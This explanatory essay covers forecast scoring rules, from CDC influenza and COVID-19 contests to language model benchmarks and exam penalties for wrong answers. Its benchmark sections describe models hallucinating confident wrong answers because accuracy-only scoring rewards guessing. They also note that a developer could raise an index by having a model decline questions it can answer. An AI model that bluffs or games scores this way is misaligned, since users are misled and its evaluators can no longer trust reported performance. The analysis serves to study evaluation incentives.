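Influenza forecasts are much easier to check than the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, because new data on the disease arrive every week. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has organized influenza forecasting contests since 2013 and began scoring probabilities in the second contest. It soon changed its scoring rule in a way that let teams improve their scores by misstating their beliefs, and it fixed the rule in 2019.

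### From a judging panel to a scoring rule

*Results from the ... Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest. Teams predicted when the season would start and peak, how long it would last, and the peak level of influenza-like illness, measured as a share of patient visits to more than 2,900 doctors and clinics. They updated their forecasts every two weeks and had to use some digital data, such as Twitter posts or Google searches.

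The CDC counted a forecast as accurate if it was within one week or one percentage point of the outcome. Three judges then scored each team out of 100, with up to 65 points for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, and up to 25 for methodology, which included how clearly the team presented its uncertainty. A team from Columbia University won the only prize, $75,000.

Nine teams submitted 13 sets of forecasts. Only one of the 13 forecasts made in early December was within a week of the actual peak, which came at the end of that month. Teams also expressed their confidence in different ways, which made the forecasts hard for health officials to compare.

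The CDC required a common format the next winter. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) explains that teams gave a probability for every possible outcome, such as a 10% chance that the season would peak in week 1, 70% in week 2 and 20% in week 3. They forecast the start of the season, the peak week, the peak level and the level of illness in each of the next four weekly reports. The CDC scored them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to what happened and left off the usual minus sign, so 0 was perfect and lower numbers were worse.

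The CDC converted each team's average logarithmic score back into a probability to make the results easier to read. It called this probability forecast skill, which is different from the skill score used in weather forecasting. A team that gave 50% to one outcome that occurred and 8% to another would have a forecast skill of √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.20. This is lower than the simple average of 0.29 because the logarithm penalizes the worse forecast heavily. The CDC also checked calibration and compared the teams with a forecast based only on past seasons.

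The Weather Bureau started a national program of rain probabilities 15 years after Brier's score, while the CDC started scoring probabilities after a single season. It probably helped that the CDC's forecasters were outside modelers who had chosen to compete, and that the public was not yet relying on their forecasts. By 2019 the CDC was using the forecasts to inform its public messages about influenza and weekly summaries for its leaders. Lutz and colleagues had little data on how anyone else used them.

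### Credit for near misses

The ordinary logarithmic score gives no credit for being close. If the season peaks in week 4, a team that gave week 4 a 5% chance gets the same score whether it put the other 95% on week 5 or on week 20. But a hospital planning its staffing would find the week 5 forecast much more useful.

The CDC therefore began to give forecasters credit for probability they placed near the outcome. In the 2015–16 contest, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, it added the probabilities for the correct outcome and its two neighbors before taking the logarithm. Later contests, which the CDC named FluSight, still allowed one week on either side for timing, and half a percentage point on either side for the level of illness.

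*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2019) showed that this rule was improper. Suppose a team is sure the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three weeks equally likely. It can submit those beliefs or claim to be certain of week 4.

| Actual peak | Probability counted, honest forecast | Score | Probability counted, "certainly week 4" | Score |
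|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 2/3 | −0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Week 5 | 2/3 | −0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.27 | | 0 |

The false claim of certainty gets a perfect score whatever happens, so a team that cares about its score should hide its uncertainty.

The rule could even reward a team for giving no chance to the outcome it thought most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a team believes there is a 60% chance of a peak in week 2, 20% in week 3 and smaller chances in weeks 4 to 6. It gets the best expected score by submitting about 91% for week 3, 9% for week 5 and 0% for week 2. Probability on week 3 also counts if the peak comes in week 2 or 4, so it adds more to the expected score than probability on week 2 does. A health official who read the submission would conclude that a peak in week 2 was impossible.

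The general reason is that the contest in effect blurred each forecast before scoring it. For a target with one neighbor on each side, the score is

log(*p*₋₁ + *p*₀ + *p*₊₁) = log((*p*₋₁ + *p*₀ + *p*₊₁) ÷ 3) + log 3,

where *p*₀ is the probability of the correct week and the others are those of its neighbors. The first term on the right is the ordinary logarithmic score of a forecast in which each week's probability has been averaged with its neighbors'. Since the ordinary score is proper, a team does best when this blurred version matches its beliefs, and that usually means submitting something sharper than it believes.

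Bracher also examined the problem using real national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. Adjusting them to exploit the rule improved the average score on all seven targets. For the level of illness one week ahead, the score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to a rise in forecast skill from 0.74 to 0.83. The adjusted forecasts were separate spikes with gaps between them, so they would have been of little use to health officials.

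Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the rule on purpose. But modelers often adjust their models to do well on a contest's measure, so teams could have exploited the rule without noticing. The Carnegie Mellon University group, which had the highest overall skill in four consecutive contests starting in 2014–15, was at least partly protected from this because it used the ordinary logarithmic score for most internal evaluation, as *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports.

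The organizers wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance", which is a reasonable aim. They could have done this with a proper score by asking teams for the probabilities of wider, fixed ranges. Bracher recommended ranking teams by a proper score and also reporting a measure that is easier to interpret.

From the 2019–20 season, the CDC scored forecasts only on the probability they gave the correct outcome. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* credits the change to Bracher's criticism and the exchange that followed. The CDC still replaced any score below −10 with −10, so that a single forecast of 0% could not ruin a team's average. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) notes that this makes the score improper. A team that gives an outcome less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance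 scores slightly better by calling it impossible and moving that probability to other outcomes. The gain is tiny compared with what teams could get from the old rule.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths every week. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

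The influenza format did not suit the new disease because no single set of ranges would have worked for both a state with 5 weekly deaths and one with 500. The Hub instead asked for 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, from the 1% quantile to the 99% quantile. One was the median, and the other 22 were paired to form 11 intervals, with stated chances of containing the outcome that ranged from 10% to 98%.

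The Hub scored these forecasts with the weighted interval score. For a single interval, the score is

width + (2 ÷ *α*) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval,

where *α* is the stated chance of a miss, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower is better. A wide interval always costs something, and a miss costs more when the team was more confident of avoiding it. To combine the intervals, the scorer multiplies each one's score by *α*/2, adds half the error of the median, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half.

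Suppose a team predicts a median of 100 deaths next week and gives only a 50% and a 90% interval. The actual number is 150.

| Part of the forecast | Width | Missed by | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | – | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 50% interval, 80 to 130 | 50 | 20 | 50 + 4 × 20 = 130 | 0.25 | 32.5 |
| 90% interval, 50 to 180 | 130 | 0 | 130 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

The contributions add up to 64, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 25.6 deaths. A team with the same median but narrower intervals, of 95 to 105 and 90 to 110, would have scored 45.4. If 100 people had died, the narrower forecast would have scored better, with 1.4 against 7.6 for the wider one.

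The weighted interval score is proper, and with many intervals it approximates the continuous ranked probability score that weather centers use. It also gives credit for near misses, as the CDC had wanted to do for influenza. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of hospital beds needed on a day when 190 were needed. Both forecasts were far too low, with a 95% quantile of 128 beds for the first and 118 for the second. The second gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The first, which would have led a hospital to prepare more beds, gets the better weighted interval score.

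### The combined forecast

Each week the Hub combined the eligible models into one forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the combined forecast with the individual models on deaths one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. It scored them relative to a simple baseline whose median was always the latest week's number of deaths and whose spread came from past weekly changes. The table shows the combined forecast, the two best individual models, the baseline and one of the least calibrated models. A relative score below 1 is better than the baseline.

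| Model | Relative weighted interval score | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

The combined forecast did only slightly better than the best individual models, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory. Of the 28 models, counting the combined forecast, 18 beat the baseline overall. The baseline's intervals were better calibrated than most teams', but its forecast that deaths would stay about the same was not very informative.

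In the CDC's 2017–18 influenza forecasting contest, a weighted combination of 21 models placed second and did better on average than any of the 21 alone, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*

The COVID-19 forecasts were least reliable when the epidemic was changing fastest. Models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

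The influenza contest later adopted the weighted interval score too. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that nine models, including the combined forecast, had 95% intervals that contained more than 90% of outcomes. The intervals again did worst at a critical time, the week of December 30, when hospital admissions peaked.

### Why ranking rewards exaggeration

In the Hub's COVID-19 results, the combined forecast ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Some overconfident models were often in the best quarter and often in the worst, because a narrow forecast does very well when it happens to be right. Ranking models by how often they came first would have favored these overconfident models over the combined forecast.

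The same problem can arise in any contest where forecasters care about their rank, even if the ranking uses a proper score. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a forecaster who knows this faces one rival, who says 60%.

| Forecast | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% (a tie) | 0.24 |
| 61% | 60% | 0.2401 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

If an event has a 60% chance of happening and a rival forecasts 60%, any higher forecast beats the rival whenever the event happens. A forecast of 100% therefore wins 60% of the time, although its expected Brier score is much worse. A forecast of 61% wins just as often with almost no loss of accuracy, but a rival who expects 61% has a reason to forecast 62%.

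Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 100%. They add that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, although a reader who understands their incentives can correct for it.

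Adding more questions makes wild exaggeration less attractive but does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a contest covers ten independent events, each with a 60% chance, and nine rivals say 60% every time. A tenth entrant who does the same has a one in ten chance of winning the tie. Saying 100% every time lowers that chance to about 6%, because nearly all the events would have to happen. Saying 61% every time raises it to 38%, because the entrant then wins whenever at least seven events happen. Real rivals disagree with one another, so an entrant has to guess what they will say.

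*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. This was a sensible way to win, but the organizers did not get Landgraf's honest probabilities, and some of the effort went into predicting competitors instead of basketball.

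It is harder to tell how much ranking distorted the CDC's forecasts. Most COVID-19 models had prediction intervals that were too narrow. A desire to come first would produce this error, but so would honestly underestimating how quickly the pandemic could change.

Exaggeration does not always harm the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which the simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts, such as pushing the average away from 50%, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can work with honest forecasts.

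### Prizes by lottery

The obvious remedy is to pay every forecaster according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues note that organizers rarely do this, because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay. They also prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, no single-prize contest can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. They therefore add chance to the choice of winner.

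In their lottery, each of *n* forecasters wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecaster now maximizes the chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score, which requires honesty. In the example with one rival, saying 60% gives a 50% chance of winning. Saying 100% gives 58% if the event happens and 18% if it doesn't, for an average of 42%. Exaggeration no longer pays.

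The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. In a contest with *n* entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance against 99 others. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many events, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

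The lottery method may need many events to reliably reward the better forecaster. If two forecasters have expected Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.24, the better one has only a 52% chance of winning each lottery, and would need about 1,700 independent events to have a 95% chance of the prize. The method also needs a score with a limit on how bad it can get, which rules out the ordinary logarithmic score.

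The second version guarantees forecasters an incentive to be honest only if they believe the events are independent, meaning that learning about one would tell them nothing about the others. This requirement is especially hard to meet in epidemics, because a new variant can raise deaths in dozens of states within the same few weeks. As a result, 1,700 forecasts of state deaths may provide far fewer than 1,700 independent tests.

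## What language model benchmarks reward now

Developers of language models also compete for rank, but most of the tests that rank their models require answers, not probabilities. A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, and a leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. The usual score is the share of correct answers, the measure Finley used for his tornado forecasts in 1884. This score does not reward a model for abstaining, or declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

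### Ten popular benchmarks

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked whether ten influential benchmarks give any credit for abstaining. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI. They chose the benchmarks in June 2025 from four leaderboards. Two of these, Stanford's HELM Capabilities leaderboard and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined several existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each ranked models on its own benchmark. The table follows a summary in their earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

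| Benchmark | What it tests | Marking | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | Match with the correct answer | None |
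| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the correct answer | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software problems | Software tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users | Another model grades from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks mark each answer, or each part of it, only as right or wrong. WildBench, the tenth, may also favor guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a language model). A reply of "I don't know" could fall in the lower range.

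When a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, however small *p* is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday but names a date anyway, which gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point.

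Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60% if it abstains on the other 400 and 64% if it guesses, but guessing also produces 360 false answers. The same zero-one scoring lets weather forecasters overstate their confidence without penalty. Some benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards bluffing.

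The survey is small and reflects the leaderboards of mid-2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same problem in MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, but these benchmarks are even older, and none is in the main index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis now publishes. There are also exceptions outside the headline rankings, such as a social bias test on HELM's Safety leaderboard in which the right answer to many questions is that the text doesn't contain enough information.

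### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

Accuracy alone can leave out a lot about how a model performs, as a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2025 shows. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Its overall accuracy was lower because it abstained more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly, since it overtook o4-mini when the researchers told both models that only right answers earned credit. OpenAI's own figures show the same pattern, with 26% wrong answers for GPT-5-mini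 and 75% for o4-mini.

Both models are out of date, and neither did well on the last row, which penalizes errors. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero there, higher than either model.

### How much the scoring matters

Scoring is only part of the explanation for hallucinations. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on questions about such facts, but developers use benchmark scores to choose their data and methods, and abstention lowers those scores.

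The argument that leaderboards cause hallucinations to persist is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much any leaderboard influenced a developer's decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained far more than o4-mini, so accuracy was not the company's only concern.

The evidence about training is more direct. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct final answers, the same rule most benchmarks use. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.), which Ravikumar cites, tested models on 20 datasets and found that reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average. That average covers only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

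### Calibration error in HELM and Humanity's Last Exam

When HELM began in 2022, it reported calibration alongside accuracy. It sorted a model's answers by the probability the model gave them, then calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct).

The invented rain forecaster gave a 90% chance of rain on a fifth of days, but it rained on only 70% of them. Its other forecasts were calibrated, so its calibration error is 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points. HELM also measured accuracy on the answers a model was most confident about, which tests whether high confidence is a useful signal. By June 2025, however, four of the five tests on HELM's flagship leaderboard gave no credit for abstention, and the fifth was WildBench.

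Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, asks models to state their confidence in each answer. Its calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For the rain forecaster, that is √(0.2 × 20²), or about 9 percentage points. Squaring this error as a fraction gives 0.008, the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

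In mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on this test, and all reported accuracies were below 30%. A model that claimed 90% confidence every time and was right on 20% of questions would have a calibration error of 70%. These results are old, but they show that models could be extremely overconfident on questions at the edge of their ability.

Accuracy determines the ranking. Calibration error is a supplementary figure and would be a poor replacement for accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have an error of 100%. A model that was right on 30% of questions could eliminate its error by giving 30% as its confidence every time, like a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

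A benchmark that scores stated confidence also has to reward correct answers, because a model could otherwise score well with deliberately wrong ones. Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot choose whether it rains, a model chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts. It could name a fruit when asked for a date, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, avoids this problem by asking models for probabilities of events the organizers chose. The questions come from forecasting websites and regularly updated data series, and nobody knows the outcomes when the models submit their forecasts. It scores the forecasts with a form of the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities.

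Models also cannot have memorized the answers to ForecastBench's questions, because the events have not happened yet. Of these benchmarks, it is the closest to weather verification, and it has the same practical drawback, because the organizers must wait for the outcomes. But it tests a narrower skill than most people want from a chatbot, since a model might give good probabilities for elections and stock prices and still invent the title of a book.

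### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that gives abstention a value in its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark on new models as they appear. The main score, now called the net score, is

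100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions.

The score ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and an abstention counts as zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%. The score doesn't otherwise reflect the model's confidence. An answer given with 55% confidence counts as much as one given with certainty, even though a lawyer checking a citation would want to know the difference.

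When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so most would have done better by declining every question.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the rest, not what share of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of the whole test.

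The next table compares GPT-5.5 with two rivals. The hallucination rates and net scores come from Artificial Analysis, whose *AA-Omniscience* page ranked GPT-5.5 third on net score that month. GPT-5.5's accuracy is also a published figure. The remaining figures are calculated from the published ones and are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
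|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but gave many more wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of the three but came second on net score because it answered far fewer questions correctly than Gemini.

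### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate can also count wrong answers to questions a model was right to attempt, though Artificial Analysis describes it as a measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to every question and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and under the net score it should answer everything. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because every question it fails to get right has a wrong answer rather than an abstention.

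A model can also get a low hallucination rate with little knowledge. On the current version of the benchmark, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. OpenAI explains that a small model may recognize its limits more easily. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

Two versions of Anthropic's Claude show why a user might want both figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). Fable 5.1 got about 1.8 percentage points more of the questions right and about 1.8 points more of them wrong, so their net scores were level at around 43. On this test, Fable 5 is the better choice for anyone whom a wrong answer harms more than a right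 one helps.

Developers can sometimes lower a model's hallucination rate without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI did this, cutting the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on both net score, with 67, and accuracy, with 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 57%. The best net score has risen from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, even though the questions have become harder.

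OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, when it runs at medium effort, a setting that limits how long a model reasons. As in April, the most accurate model is not the one least likely to guess wrongly.

Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained their models on them. This does not seem to have distorted the results much. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

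### The weight of abstention in a headline ranking

Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists often cite. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the weights in version 5.0. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The index includes neither the calibration error nor ForecastBench.

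The other tests mostly involve completing tasks, such as fixing software or analyzing documents, and Artificial Analysis' short descriptions of them mention no credit for abstention. On that basis, 5% of the index directly rewards declining to answer. In April, GPT-5.5 led an earlier version of the overall index, which also included AA-Omniscience, by 3 points despite its hallucination rate.

But within AA-Omniscience, the 5% is enough to change what a developer should aim for. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 7.9 index points from accuracy and 2.1 from its non-hallucination rate. The table shows what would happen if the model changed its response on 1% of the questions, with partial answers counted as abstentions.

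| Change | Points from accuracy | Points from non-hallucination rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to "I don't know" | 0 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| From wrong to right | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.21 |
| From "I don't know" to right | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

For this model, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the index slightly more than replacing it with the right answer. Replacing an abstention with the right answer would lower the index, because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't get right. That group is small, and removing an abstention from it increases the share of wrong answers.

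A developer could in theory exploit this by making Fable 5.2 decline some questions it can answer. The largest possible gain is about 0.06 points, from declining 3.5% of the questions, which is too little to matter when leading models differ by a point or more on the index. The effect also depends on the model. For a model with 20% accuracy that declines a fifth of the questions, turning 1% of the questions from abstentions into right answers would add about 0.05 points.

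The choice of formula matters more when models differ a lot in how often they decline. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of only about 52% to earn as many index points from AA-Omniscience as Fable 5.2, even though its net score would be about 50, compared with Fable's 67. The net score rewards both learning an answer and declining instead of guessing wrongly, and it has neither of these odd effects, so giving it the whole 15% would be a simple improvement.

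Other summaries of AI progress report such measures separately from capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, covers AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI. Hallucination tests used to get less attention. The previous year's edition said they had "struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

### What developers publish

Developers have begun to report more than accuracy in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 gave error rates on SimpleQA as well as accuracy. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, with one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. OpenAI's published rules for its models also rank a wrong answer below no answer, but don't specify by how much.

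These figures are not always prominent, and they can change after publication. The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but not hallucination or calibration. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that within three hours OpenAI had changed this figure to 2% and lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were "our best estimate of available model performance."

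Artificial Analysis' rates for the same two models were 51% and 92%. Both sources show a large improvement, but the levels are so different that a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of how reliable the models are. Much depends on the questions, and much can depend on the denominator. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini give three different hallucination rates:

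| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% |
| Questions the model answered | 57% | 79% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 25% | 97% |

None of these rates measures calibration, because the models chose whether to answer but never stated a probability. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 does include a reliability diagram. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities were close to the diagonal after it learned to predict text, but much further from it after additional training as an assistant.

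## Penalties for wrong answers, from school exams to language models

A benchmark that counts only right answers gives models a reason to guess. To discourage guessing, examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers and given zero for blanks. The size of the penalty determines how sure a test-taker should be before answering.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention scores zero. A test-taker whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect it to earn

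*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points. This is above zero only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

The table applies the rule to several penalties.

| Penalty | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected points at 60% | Expected points at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ¼ | 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

A test-taker who is 60% sure should answer if the penalty is 1 but abstain if it is 3. Like the cost-loss rule for weather forecasts, the penalty turns a judgment about consequences into a probability threshold. A penalty of 3 suits someone for whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

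Examiners can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to understand.

### The SAT's quarter-point penalty

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. On a question with five options, a blind guess earned an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points, the same as leaving the question blank. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of being right and could expect to gain about 0.06 points by guessing. According to Inside Higher Ed, students played "strategy games" to decide whether they had ruled out enough options to make a guess worthwhile.

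In March 2014 the College Board (2014), which owns the SAT, announced that it would remove the penalty for wrong answers from the redesigned exam in spring 2016. It called the new scoring simpler and more transparent, and encouraged students to answer every question. The SAT also faced commercial competition from the ACT, which had no such penalty. The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) reports that about 1.8 million students had taken the ACT the previous year, and 1.7 million the SAT.

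The College Board's decision to drop the SAT's penalty for wrong answers is weak evidence against penalties for language models. The SAT's penalty only discouraged students from answering when they were less than 20% confident, so it barely discouraged guessing. People also act on what a chatbot tells them, which they don't do with a student's exam answers.

### Willingness to guess

Penalties also make scores depend on how willing people are to take risks. Suppose two students each know the answers to 40 SAT questions and are 50% sure of another 20. The one who answers all 60 can expect 40 + 20 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 47.5 points, while the one who leaves the 20 blank gets 40.

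Baldiga, in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, used practice questions from SAT history tests to study how penalties for wrong answers affect guessing. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but when there was one, women answered significantly fewer than men, although they knew as much and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of this gap. People who skipped questions did significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

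Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that women had been skipping more questions than men and that this difference shrank after the change. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest students.

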